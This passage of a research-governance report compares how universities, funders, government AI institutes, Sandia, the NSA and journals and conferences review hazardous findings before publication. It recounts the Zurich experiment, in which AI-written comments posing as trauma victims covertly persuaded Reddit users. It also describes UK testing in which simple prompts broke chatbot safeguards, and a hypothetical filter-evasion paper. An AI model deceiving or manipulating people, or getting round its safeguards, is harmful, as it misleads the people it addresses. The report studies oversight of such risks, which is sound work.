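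OpenAI similarly used posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, to test how persuasive its models were. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the forum's moderators compared this favourably with an experiment on people who had not consented. By the standards of research ethics, the moderators were right about how the researchers got their data, but a persuasive model is equally useful to a scammer either way.

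SACHRP, a committee that advises the American health department, recommended in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that IRBs also identify and reduce risks to non-subjects whom the research is likely to put at risk. This would help bystanders, such as other users who read a thread during an online experiment. It is much less clear that it would help someone defrauded a year later by a reader of the published study, because the exclusion for long-range effects would still apply.

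Boards may also lack the necessary expertise. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025), which draws on interviews with researchers, warns that IRBs may not understand the data, methods or risks of security studies. It cites past studies in which peer reviewers raised problems that an IRB had not flagged. Removing the exclusion would therefore require many boards to answer a question they are poorly equipped for.

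### The Zurich persuasion experiment

Over four months, researchers at the University of Zurich posted 1,783 AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, without telling its users, to see whether language models could change their minds. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In one version of the experiment, a model first guessed the other user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

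An ethics committee reviewed the plan because the experiment involved people. A university spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025) that the committee had reviewed a project on using AI to reduce political polarization, and that one of its four studies used chatbots in online forums. The committee warned the researchers that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, the university said in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. But the committee's decisions were "not legally binding", so it had to rely on the researchers to follow them.

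In April 2025 the forum's moderators made the experiment public and asked the university to block publication. According to Retraction Watch, the project's leader received a formal warning, but the university replied that blocking publication was outside its purview. It added that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal and the insights important.

Reddit's chief legal officer then announced formal legal demands, and the university said the researchers had decided not to publish. The timing suggests that public anger and the legal threat changed their minds, though published accounts do not include their reasons. No reviewer made the decision, and the committee that knew the project best had favoured publication.

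The decision also came late. The researchers had already shared a preliminary write-up. When they closed public access to it, Retraction Watch linked to a copy it had downloaded, so anyone could still read the main findings.

The Decoder reports that the moderators feared publication would encourage more unauthorized experiments, while the researchers argued that their findings would help people defend themselves against manipulation by AI. The two sides hardly discussed the information hazard, namely whether the findings would help manipulators more than defenders. The reform that followed also focuses on unauthorized experiments. According to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, the university promised a stricter process in which researchers would coordinate with online communities beforehand. That should prevent another experiment like this one, but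 it would not affect the doctoral student with the public posts, who would have nobody to coordinate with.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review (ESR), established in 2020, is the best-studied alternative to review by an institutional review board (IRB). It covers the risks to society that an IRB leaves out. Researchers who win a grant from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) cannot receive the funds until they have completed the review.

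Stanford HAI (2024) describes the procedure in a submission to the US National Science Foundation. Applicants write a statement that describes their project's risks, the people it could affect, and what the team will do about each risk. A template lists common problems, because most applicants have no training in ethics. A panel from several disciplines then comments on whether the precautions are adequate, asks for missing details, and adds risks the team overlooked. The team revises its plan, sometimes more than once. If the panel still believes the risks outweigh the benefits, it informs the funder.

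Bernstein and colleagues, who founded the ESR, published an evaluation of its first year in 2021. The panel had reviewed 41 proposals and asked some teams for further revisions. The evaluators sorted the panel's comments by topic, then surveyed and interviewed researchers who had been through the process. The panel's most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the failure to involve a wide enough range of people, dual use, and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers who answered, 58% felt the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to submit future projects to it. The Stanford Daily puts the figure for influence on design at 67% among the smaller group who had gone through extra rounds with the panel.

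These are encouraging answers for a compulsory process, but they are weak evidence that the review made research safer, mainly because the evaluators measured opinions and not harm. The evaluation had no control group, so nobody knows how many teams would have changed their plans anyway after talking with colleagues. "Influenced the design" could mean that a team dropped a dangerous dataset or that it added a paragraph about intended uses. The willingness to return is even harder to interpret, since returning is a condition of funding. The evaluators were also assessing their own programme, and with only 41 proposals, a few different answers would have changed the percentages noticeably.

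A funder could learn more by sending a random half of its successful proposals to the panel. Outsiders could then judge the papers and code from both halves without knowing which projects the panel had seen. This would show whether the review changed what researchers released, though it would not measure harm, which is probably too rare to count.

By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, from more than 250 researchers. Stanford HAI reports that bias came up in 80% of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. The misuse figure is surprisingly high for ordinary university AI research. It shows that people readily think of misuse when a form and a panel prompt them to, but also that the mere possibility of misuse is a poor trigger for hazard review, since reviewers would have to escalate about three in five projects. The published figures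 do not separate serious dangers from remote ones.

One case from the same submission is much closer to hazard review. A team proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realized from the examples in the template that someone could use it to find poisons. The team promised to publicize the tool's proper uses and to monitor how people used it. The panel thought this was too little for a tool so attractive to malicious users. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily came back for more advice. The ESR then began work on a framework for preventing misuse of AI in biomedicine. The review evidently changed what the researchers did, but they were unusually willing, and a team that wanted only its funding could have stopped much sooner.

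There is little evidence that other organizations have copied the ESR. Stanford University (2023) said that other programmes and schools on its campus were exploring the approach and that "several major tech companies" were using it as a model. It did not name the companies. CASBS, a Stanford research centre that helps run the ESR, has received foundation money to expand it.

### Policies in Britain, Europe and China

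British universities have written a lot about AI, but mostly about using chatbots. Uttley (2026), in *Review and Analysis of UK Institutional Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use*, examined the guidance that 44 universities had made public by September 2025. The guidance at 27 of them was mainly about teaching and assessment, and only 12 had separate rules or advice for research. The policies commonly recognized the risks of confidentiality breaches, copyright problems, errors and bias, and results that others cannot reproduce, but not the risk that published findings could be misused. Uttley reviewed public guidance on the use of AI tools, so a university might address dangerous findings in another document or in one that only its staff can read.

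The University of Leeds tells researchers that using or developing AI tools does not in itself require an ethics review, though other aspects of a project may, and that it is reconsidering this policy. Gaps in review extend beyond misuse. Gold (2026) argues in *Pushing the Limits* that the environmental effects of research that needs a lot of computing power also often escape review, because ethics policies define the subject poorly.

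Some European policies that appear to address the problem use "dual use" in another sense. The University of Malta's policy on dual-use research covers algorithms and AI, but it defines dual use as having both civilian and military applications. An office using this definition will naturally focus on export licences and foreign partners. It might examine the persuasion project's co-authors closely without considering how scammers could use the research.

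Germany has gone further towards reviewing misuse itself. The DFG, the country's main research funder, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, have encouraged universities and institutes to set up Committees for Ethics in Security-Relevant Research (KEFs, by their German abbreviation). These committees advise researchers in any field, and the two organizations' recommendations cover both the research and the publication of its results. In some cases, researchers may need to suspend a project or not start it. A joint committee of the DFG and the Leopoldina guides the KEFs, and some of its members tried out its assessment questions on an AI study in a simulated consultation. In that study, software meant to screen medicines for toxicity had identified thousands of highly toxic and largely unknown substances within hours. The exercise shows that the questions can be applied to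 AI, but it was an easy test because it was a simulation run by members of the committee that wrote the questions.

Germany's committees for ethics in security-relevant research (KEFs) are mainly advisory, but funders can require researchers to consult them. In a 2024 call for proposals, the German research ministry required applicants with security-relevant projects to consult their institution's KEF, if it had one, and document the result. The European Union's main research programme, Horizon Europe, requires every applicant to complete an ethics self-assessment that covers misuse. Brenneis (2025) argues in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research* that research ethics committees should regularly assess these risks, using checklists and reviews designed for AI. The Wissenschaftsrat (2025), the government's science advisory council, expected Germany's planned National Platform for Research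 Security to start in autumn 2026.

China's trial *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review*, issued in 2023, require universities and companies doing ethically sensitive AI research to have an ethics committee. Outside experts must check the committee's decision on certain kinds of work, including the development of algorithms that can mobilize public opinion or guide social consciousness. The measures are unusual in singling out this kind of work, which would probably include the student's persuasion model. However, a government that controls political speech has its own reasons to watch such research, so this rule cannot be taken simply as a safety measure.

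### Funding stage or manuscript stage

The persuasion project could meet several kinds of reviewer, depending on where the student works and who pays.

| Reviewer | When they see the project | Can they consider misuse by readers? | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| American IRB | Before it starts, if it counts as research on people | No | Refuse approval |
| Stanford's ESR | Before the grant money arrives | Yes | Ask for changes and advise the funder |
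| German KEF | When researchers ask, or when a funder requires it | Yes | Advise |
| Conference ethics reviewers | After the paper is written | Yes | Recommend conditions or rejection at that conference |

A panel at the funding stage could suggest that the student train a model to recognize manipulative replies rather than write them, or agree in advance to keep the trained model private. By the time a conference reviewer sees the paper, changing what the model does is no longer practical, and the model may already be public. Stanford HAI adds that review should be compulsory before funding if it is to reach every applicant, because voluntary review attracts mainly researchers who already care about the risks.

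Funders' forms can discourage applicants from disclosing possible harms. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that many funders ask about public benefit and social need, which gives applicants little incentive to mention harm. Holding the ethics review after the scientific review can reduce this problem. In Horizon 2020, the predecessor of Horizon Europe, the ethics review usually came after the scientific scoring and covered only proposals in line for funding, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. At least two independent experts carried out the full screening. Applicants who admit a danger after the scientific scoring have less to lose, because their proposals have already succeeded on scientific merit.

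The main weakness of funding-stage review is that it covers only projects that need a grant from a funder that requires it. The persuasion project needs public data and modest computing, which a student might pay for out of a general stipend. A panel might also reasonably approve a study of persuasive writing without foreseeing that the finished model would outperform professional campaigners.

A manuscript reviewer can examine the actual result and ask about particular files. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) tracks papers after conference reviewers raise ethical concerns. Even a university that reviewed projects at both the proposal and manuscript stages would need a way to identify unfunded work. A short question on the form that students file before submitting a thesis or paper would probably identify more of it than another committee would.

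### The objection from academic freedom

In September 2024, the NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* (2024) asked for advice on how to consider ethics, safety and security when deciding on grants. Stanford scholars recommended asking applicants about possible harm to society. COGR's *Response to NSF RFI on CHIPS and Science Act, Section 10343* (2024), written for research institutions, was much warier and objected to "the impossible task of trying to predict what an unknown malfeasor may do" with basic research. COGR feared that such demands would discourage scientists from any research that carried a risk and drive the best of them to private companies, which have fewer rules.

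Researchers can sometimes predict how their work might be misused. The toxicity team at Stanford, for example, used a template to identify a plausible misuse of its own tool. Predicting which of many plausible misuses will happen is far harder, and a funder that refused grants based on such guesses would do damage. The concern that review will drive researchers to private companies is more serious for AI than for most fields, because a researcher who leaves for a company can continue the same project there. That is a reason to keep review light and quick, but not obviously a reason to have none.

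Like COGR, the DFG and the Leopoldina hold that nobody can reliably predict how people will use research results, but they reach a different conclusion. They infer that laws can control the risks only to a limited extent and that researchers should therefore govern themselves. The German constitution guarantees freedom of research, and in their view that freedom gives scientists a special responsibility to think about misuse. An advisory KEF fits this reasoning well because the researcher keeps the final decision. The drawback is that researchers can hear the committee's advice and go ahead regardless, as they could in Zurich.

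Stanford makes the review a condition of funding. No one has a right to a particular grant, and a researcher who dislikes the process can look for money elsewhere. That is a fair defense as long as other funding exists. If every large funder adopted the same panel with the same views, a researcher with an unpopular project would have nowhere else to apply, and the condition would work much like a ban. Broad criteria increase this danger, because a panel that may object to anything bad for society can reject work for political reasons, which the Common Rule's exclusion helps to prevent. A panel that could object only to deliberate misuse with the potential for serious harm would have fewer grounds for doing so.

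COGR suggested a compromise in which the NSF would require a detailed assessment only in programmes it identified as higher-risk. Elsewhere, applicants would sign a default statement that they had considered the risks and found none that were significant, with an optional space for anything unusual. This would spare most researchers a lot of paperwork. It would work badly for AI if the NSF sorted programmes by subject, because the persuasion project could easily fall under a linguistics programme that the NSF had not identified as higher-risk.

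## Publication review at government AI institutes and national laboratories

Government scientists usually need their employer's approval before they release anything, whereas university researchers can often publish despite a committee's concerns about misuse. Governments also hold secret intelligence about attackers, so their reviewers should be better placed than most to judge whether a paper is dangerous. But most of the checks that government bodies describe publicly concern other matters, such as state secrets, export law or a partner's confidential data.

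### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced AI models, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) states that the institute keeps the details of its methods confidential because revealing them would allow manipulation. The institute aims to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on information that is proprietary, sensitive or related to national security.

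Secrecy about methods keeps a test useful, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. The restriction on proprietary information protects the developer's business, and national security information may be classified. A finding that would help an ordinary criminal would probably count as "sensitive", but the institute's note on evaluations doesn't define the word or identify who chooses which results to publish.

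The same 2024 statement includes a result very similar to the hypothetical filter paper's. The institute worked with the company Faculty AI to try to get past chatbots' safeguards. It reported that basic prompts broke them immediately and that more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours, but it named neither the models nor the prompts. This showed policymakers how weak the safeguards were without giving attackers much they could use, but outside researchers had no way to check the result. The same treatment would remove the explanation of the method, as well as the working inputs, from the filter team's paper.

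The UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* states that the institute's first technical post on its evaluations gave "headline results" for models that were already public. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute later published its first public analysis of trends across the tests it had run since November 2023. AI companies, national security partners and other governments get more than the public does, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* explains that the findings feed into the institute's daily work with them. This is a form of managed access, although the institute does not call it that.

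The UK AI Security Institute wrote in its research agenda, which the trade association techUK (2025) summarized in May, that it could not publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives because the work was sensitive. Withholding objectives as well as methods makes sense as a guard against attention hazards. In June 2026, however, the institute announced that it was releasing some of the software behind its evaluations. It seems to be sharing software for running tests while withholding much of what it tests. This is sensible because other evaluators can use the software, but a published list of hard questions about pathogens could guide an attacker and would soon be useless as a test.

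### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with the center since 2024, had renegotiated their agreements.

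Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so a detailed report on such a test could be unusually hazardous. NIST announced that the agreements support information-sharing and testing in classified environments. It did not specify what CAISI may publish, who clears the text, or whether the developer sees it first, though the agreements may well settle these questions. Classified testing would give the government more control over results than it had over the H5N1 bird flu papers, which came from research done in an open setting.

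A developer's right to check an evaluator's text could allow it to correct mistakes, remove trade secrets or block the conclusions. Some of METR's past agreements even required company approval. Under the British institute's restriction on proprietary information, somebody has to identify that information. The developer is the obvious candidate, but it doesn't need a veto to do this.

Under American export law, research stops counting as "fundamental" if a sponsor must approve the paper before publication, but not if the sponsor only reviews it, according to a staff training course on export controls from Sandia National Laboratories (2015). NSDD-189 also protects fundamental research. An agreement between a government institute and an AI developer could make the same distinction. The developer would have a fixed time to comment and mark its trade secrets, and the institute would decide what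 to publish.

### Clearance at a nuclear weapons laboratory

A Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia, a US national laboratory, for the Department of Energy's nuclear security agency. In a security briefing, Sandia National Laboratories (2025) told staff to get a formal review before releasing information widely.

The author first needs a derivative classifier, an employee with written authority to determine whether a document is classified. Sandia National Laboratories' *Getting Started with Classified* warns authors to choose the right one. Each classifier is trained in particular technologies, and a fact that is unclassified in one programme may be secret in another.

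Under its records manual, Sandia National Laboratories also requires a review for sensitivity, intellectual property and partnerships. The author's line managers and the managers in charge of the laboratory's "common look and feel" must approve the work. In one training session, Sandia listed separate specialists for classification, export control, release approval, and patents and other companies' information.

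The table shows how these checks might apply if the filter team worked at Sandia.

| Check | What the reviewer looks for | Type of ground | Likely result for the filter paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Information that government guidance makes secret | Classification | Passes, unless the filters protect a classified system |
| Sensitivity | Unclassified information with legal limits on its release | Partly hazard | Uncertain |
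| Export control | Technical data that may need a licence to reach foreigners | Security and trade policy | Possibly a delay |
| Patents and partners | Inventions worth protecting, or another company's secrets | Commercial | A delay if a filter maker supplied confidential details |
| Management and style | Suitability and presentation | Policy | Passes |

A method that helps criminals defeat chatbots could pass every check without anyone asking how many criminals it would help. The classification reviewer is the most highly trained reviewer in the chain but only applies existing guidance, so a danger the guidance doesn't cover is unclassified by default.

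A better legal model for the sensitivity check is a 1981 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act, described in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* (1987), a study for Congress. The amendment lets the Secretary of Energy forbid the release of certain unclassified information if its release could seriously harm the public by "significantly increasing the likelihood" of illegal weapons production, theft or sabotage. This is a test of uplift, and it became law decades before anyone proposed one for AI. It applies only to nuclear matters, but the wording would suit a general hazard review quite well.

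Each item in the system gets a number beginning with SAND. Slides on foreign travel, including personal vacations, from Sandia National Laboratories (2022) are numbered SAND2021-14892C. If the laboratory assigns these numbers in order, it handled nearly 15,000 items in 2021. With so much routine material, a reviewer has little time for any one paper unless something marks it as unusual. The numbers do not show how many items the reviewers changed or stopped, or why.

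### When NIST had to consult the NSA

NIST once shared control over its disclosures with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects those of the American government. A 1989 memorandum, reprinted in Abernathy's *The NSA Papers* (1992), created a working group with three members from each agency. The group had to check that certain computer security techniques were consistent with national security before NIST made them public. If the agencies still disagreed after 60 days, either could take the dispute to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and it could then go to the President.

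The NSA insisted that its ability to object was not a veto. Formally it was right, but the memorandum barred any action until the dispute was resolved, so an objection could delay a technique for as long as the dispute lasted. NIST's director testified in 1992 that he had not referred any issues to the White House since taking office in 1990. The agencies may have agreed about everything, or NIST may have given way before a dispute got that far.

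The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) cites congressional analysts' conclusion that staff negotiations could delay, change or end NIST's work on a standard without public notice. Officials at both agencies disagreed. The memorandum covered security techniques, not research papers in general, but it shows that even a well-designed appeal process can leave no record if the weaker side never uses it.

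### The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers

The closest historical trial of hazard review in computer science began with a dispute between university researchers and the US government over encryption. In the mid-1970s, the researchers started publishing powerful encryption methods, a field the NSA had largely had to itself. In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to the organizers of a conference, warning that its speakers might be breaking arms-export law, though the agency called the letter a personal initiative. The next year the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, to keep an encryption device secret or risk two years in prison. It withdrew the order after protests.

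The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, first sought a law to restrict cryptography research. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) recounts that the proposal had no political support and Inman turned to voluntary review as a compromise. A nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group, which included university scientists and the NSA's general counsel, worked out the details and reported in 1981.

Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, explains that the group rejected compulsory review partly because its members, who had no security clearances, could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. Under the voluntary scheme, authors sent a manuscript to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency could ask for changes, deletions or a delay, and would explain its reasons "to the extent feasible". An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two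 chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. An author who lost the appeal could still publish.

Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge that applies directly to real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might be the first step towards a compulsory one.

Wallerstein and the Office of Technology Assessment both give early figures for the scheme. In the New York Times article *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, Markoff (1989) quotes an NSA spokeswoman who gave a later figure.

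| Figures up to | Papers sent in | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | About 46 | The NSA saw security implications in 2, and the parties settled both | Wallerstein |
| 1984 | About 200 | The NSA challenged 9, of which authors changed 6 and withdrew 3 | Office of Technology Assessment |
| 1989 | Not given | The NSA approved about 93% | Markoff |

The share of papers that the NSA questioned was about 4% in 1982 and 4.5% in 1984. Based on the 1989 figure, it rose to 7%, though the agency may have counted differently by then. These rates cover only authors who volunteered for review, and those who expected objections had the most reason not to volunteer.

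By 1984 researchers had changed or withdrawn all nine papers the NSA had challenged, although the agency had no legal power to demand it. This is much firmer evidence that review changes papers than a survey in which researchers say a panel influenced them. But the NSA supplied the figures on challenged papers, and it had other ways to apply pressure. It advised on export licences and grant proposals, and according to a former director it had sponsored 260 secrecy orders on patent applications. An author could reasonably worry about the consequences of refusing a request.

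In 1982 the Defense Department forced the withdrawal of about 100 unclassified papers from a single engineering meeting, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The NSA's voluntary scheme had led to only three withdrawals in its first few years.

### The Xerox paper and the end of the scheme

In 1989 Ralph Merkle, a scientist at Xerox, wrote a paper on fast, cheap encryption. Xerox showed it to government officials while seeking an export licence for a program, and Xerox executives said the NSA had asked the company not to publish it. The NSA's spokeswoman said the agency had no record of a review. Xerox withheld the paper but called this a business decision. Merkle had sent the draft to colleagues for comment, and one of them then gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 sites on a computer network. Merkle disagreed with what Gilmore did.

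If Xerox's account is right, the NSA made a request that its own records did not show, and the 93% figure may leave out other informal requests. The leak also shows that a reviewer can do little once a draft is circulating among colleagues. Wallerstein had reported in 1982 that the NSA disliked reading manuscripts at the same time as journals did, and feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through.

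Later accounts say the scheme caused little trouble. A panel of the ACM (1994), a society of computer scientists, found it still running after 14 years. The panel reported that some authors had decided not to publish at the NSA's request, but that the NSA had made few requests and academics did not feel imposed upon. The National Research Council wrote much the same two years later, but it relied on the ACM panel's account, so its report is not independent evidence.

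Corrigan-Gibbs, by contrast, says the scheme lasted a decade and quotes Inman's recollection that it "fell apart" because of an explosion in the uses of cryptography. It probably faded gradually and never formally closed. It had suited a field with a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and fewer than 100 papers a year. Once banks, software companies and hobbyists all needed encryption, one agency could no longer ask everyone to cooperate voluntarily. AI research is far larger and more international than cryptography was in 1989, so a purely voluntary scheme run by one government would probably miss most of the relevant papers.

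The NSA also tried to identify dangerous work earlier, by reading grant proposals sent to the National Science Foundation. It approved one from Ronald Rivest, who used the money to help develop RSA, an encryption method that came to protect much of the internet's traffic. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, the proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". The best-informed reviewers in the country missed what was probably the most consequential project in their field, which suggests that relying on review at the funding stage alone is a serious risk.

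Inman later concluded that the danger was smaller than he had feared, because foreign governments and companies adopted strong encryption more slowly than the NSA expected. He also told Corrigan-Gibbs that he would now ask how quickly the new methods could protect American companies' secrets. The NSA had therefore overestimated the harm from publication and undervalued the benefit to defenders. Reviewers rarely say publicly that they would decide differently, but this is one official's hindsight, and the agency's efforts to keep strong methods out of national standards may have slowed their spread.

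### How government reviewers differ from company reviewers

Government institutes don't sell AI models, so they avoid the most obvious conflict of interest in company review, but they can have other conflicts. Developers choose whether to take part in CAISI's testing, which gives CAISI a reason to stay on good terms with them, and it is also the AI industry's main contact in the American government. NIST says the companies' earlier agreements were renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directives, so political priorities could also affect what CAISI publishes. The NSA had a more direct conflict, because part of its job was to break codes and every paper that helped banks protect their data could make that job harder.

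The NSA knew more about cryptography than the people whose papers it read, an advantage no AI institute can match. The UK institute had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024, while AI companies employ many more people with inside knowledge of their models. However, a government can bring in specialists on weapons or crime whom a company might struggle to hire.

The strongest argument for government review is that governments have secret information. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can run evaluations on national security issues, because these require "access to very sensitive knowledge". A reviewer who knows that a criminal group is trying to bypass chatbot filters can judge much better than a company how much a paper on those filters would help. But the reviewer may not be able to tell the authors about the group. Before the dispute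 of 1977, the Stanford cryptographer Martin Hellman tried to avoid sensitive topics, but NSA staff would not tell him which ones they were. Authors who never hear the reasons for a decision cannot correct the reviewer's mistakes or learn to plan safer projects. An appeal panel with security clearances and members from outside the agency can partly remedy this by examining the secret evidence on the authors' behalf.

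Governments are also easier to hold to account than private companies, at least in principle. Members of Congress could commission a study of the NSA's influence on research, and a newspaper reporter could obtain the agency's written answers and the text of its agreement with NIST. Nobody has a comparable right to see a private company's review records.

This advantage depends on what officials disclose. NIST has given the number of evaluations CAISI completed, but not how many reports it withheld. "A select portion" of the UK institute's results could mean a tenth or nine-tenths. Outsiders cannot tell whether either institute is too cautious or too lax, or whether hazard much affects its decisions, without knowing how many papers were submitted, changed and stopped, and the grounds for each decision. Publishing these totals need not reveal anything dangerous. Even the NSA disclosed during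 the Cold War how many cryptography papers it had challenged and how many their authors had withdrawn.

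## Counts from journals, conferences and preprint servers

Journals and conferences have published more totals of this kind than governments or AI companies have, but they are scattered and hard to compare. The life-sciences figures concern misuse, while the machine-learning figures nearly always cover ethics review as a whole, so a paper with a copyright problem counts the same as one that would help a criminal. Reviewers in both fields very rarely reject a paper on these grounds, which could mean that few papers are dangerous or that reviewers miss the ones that are.

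### Life-sciences journals and funders

In 2003 an informal group of 32 journal editors, most of them American, agreed on voluntary guidelines for modifying or rejecting papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefit to society. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, collected figures on the reviews that followed. The journals of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) sent 3 manuscripts out of a sample of 16,000 for extra biosecurity review, or about 1 in 5,300. Nature Publishing Group saw dual-use potential in 28 of the 74,000 biology papers it received between 2005 and 2008, or about 1 in 2,600, and rejected none of them for that reason.

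Funders also flagged very little. By the end of 2006, the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, had picked out three grant proposals for extra scrutiny and decided that none was a concern on balance. Between 2009 and early 2014, its staff flagged two more to the funding committee, which rejected both on scientific merit rather than over possible misuse. Rappert does not say how many applications the trust received, so we cannot calculate what share it flagged.

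*Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes how ASM screens manuscripts for its 16 journals. Software searches each manuscript for worrying terms, including the names of organisms and toxins on a US government list. The journals also assess each manuscript with a set of questions about its dual-use potential. If either check raises a concern, the editor-in-chief reviews the manuscript more closely and may consult a committee that includes current and former members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, the body that reviewed the H5N1 papers. As of February 2023, ASM had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns, though it had published some with an accompanying editorial.

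ASM's count of zero is informative because ASM was checking for dual-use manuscripts, which most journals probably were not. Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*, reports a survey of 400 randomly chosen life-sciences journals. Of the 155 that replied, only 12 (7.7%) had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and 9 (5.8%) had reviewed such a manuscript in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use papers without having heard the term, and another seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review. The survey is old, but nine years later Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, still wrote that only a minority of life-sciences journals had written policies.

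None of the publishers that counted refused a manuscript, but other journals have. Musunuri and colleagues mention one that rejected manuscripts on smallpox and anthrax over security concerns, and they count two manuscripts, not one, from which the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* withheld the botulinum sequences. In 2005 the American health department asked another journal not to publish an analysis of how terrorists might poison the milk supply. The journal published it anyway, arguing in an editorial that open inquiry makes the public safer.

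Editors have usually preferred milder measures than rejection. According to Imperiale and Casadevall, journals that received papers on making viruses more dangerous almost always published them in full, generally after asking the authors for more detail about safety and security precautions. Berns adds that editors have several times persuaded authors to remove or modify details. Counts of rejections don't include these cases. Springer's current policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, lets the publisher commission a peer review solely to assess the risk of misuse, and decline a paper if that risk outweighs the benefit. Springer expects this to happen "only very rarely". The policy is not limited to biology, so it could in principle apply to the hypothetical filter paper.

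### Machine-learning conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, which review complete papers much as journals do. At the largest ones, a technical reviewer who notices an ethical problem ticks a box, and the conference may then ask a separate group of volunteer ethics reviewers for comments.

NeurIPS, one of the biggest of these conferences, first tried ethics review in 2020. Its organizers sent only flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics reviewers, 13 in all. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, the conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise their discussion of broader impact or remove problematic datasets. Because all 13 had strong technical reviews, the conference probably rejected the four on ethical grounds.

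In 2021 NeurIPS sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, even if its science was weak. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, report that technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The organizers set conditions for eight papers and eventually accepted them all. They rejected one other paper because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the final version was due. A separate track for datasets rejected another paper partly on ethical grounds. Bengio and colleagues wanted the reviews to be "educational, not prohibitive", so the low number of rejections is a poor measure of how many papers deserved to be rejected.

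NeurIPS (2023) reported that the share of flagged papers fell from 4.37% in 2022 to 3.77% in 2023. The ethics chairs took this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but the main track's figures hardly support that. Reviewers could flag a paper without naming a concern in 2022 but not in 2023, and 80 of the 362 main-track flags in 2022 named none. Excluding those blank flags, the main-track rate rose from 2.7% to 3.2%, although some reviewers who would have left the field blank in 2022 may simply have ticked a concern in 2023. The overall rate reached 5.48% in 2024, according to a fact sheet from NeurIPS (2024). The next fact sheet, from NeurIPS (2025), lists 641 ethics reviewers and 21,575 submissions but doesn't give the number of flags.

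The number of papers flagged at NeurIPS 2022 is uncertain. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) counted 500 in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, but the conference reported 474 a year later. Luccioni and colleagues found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of the 419 main-track papers in their count. In the datasets track, they confirmed problems in 31 papers and thought four were serious enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance, but left the final decision to the track's chairs.

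ICLR, another large conference, had 190 flagged papers in 2023. The program chairs, who run the conference, read all of them and sent the harder cases to an ethics committee, which discussed at least 20 in detail. ICLR accepted five on condition that the authors address the committee's concerns. It accepted the others after clarification or rejected them on technical merit, so it rejected none on ethical grounds alone. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* found 107 flagged submissions at ICLR in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. ICLR (2026) reported 19,525 valid submissions, so about 5.6% were flagged that year.

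Language technology conferences have similar figures. NAACL (2021) reported that reviewers flagged 143 of 1,797 main-track submissions, or 8%. Reviewers for the 2024 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) flagged 391 papers, but ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) show that the ethics chairs thought only 75 needed a full ethics review. The ethics committee recommended rejecting four. Authors in this system choose a conference after they get their reviews, and only one of the four papers went on to ACL, which rejected it.

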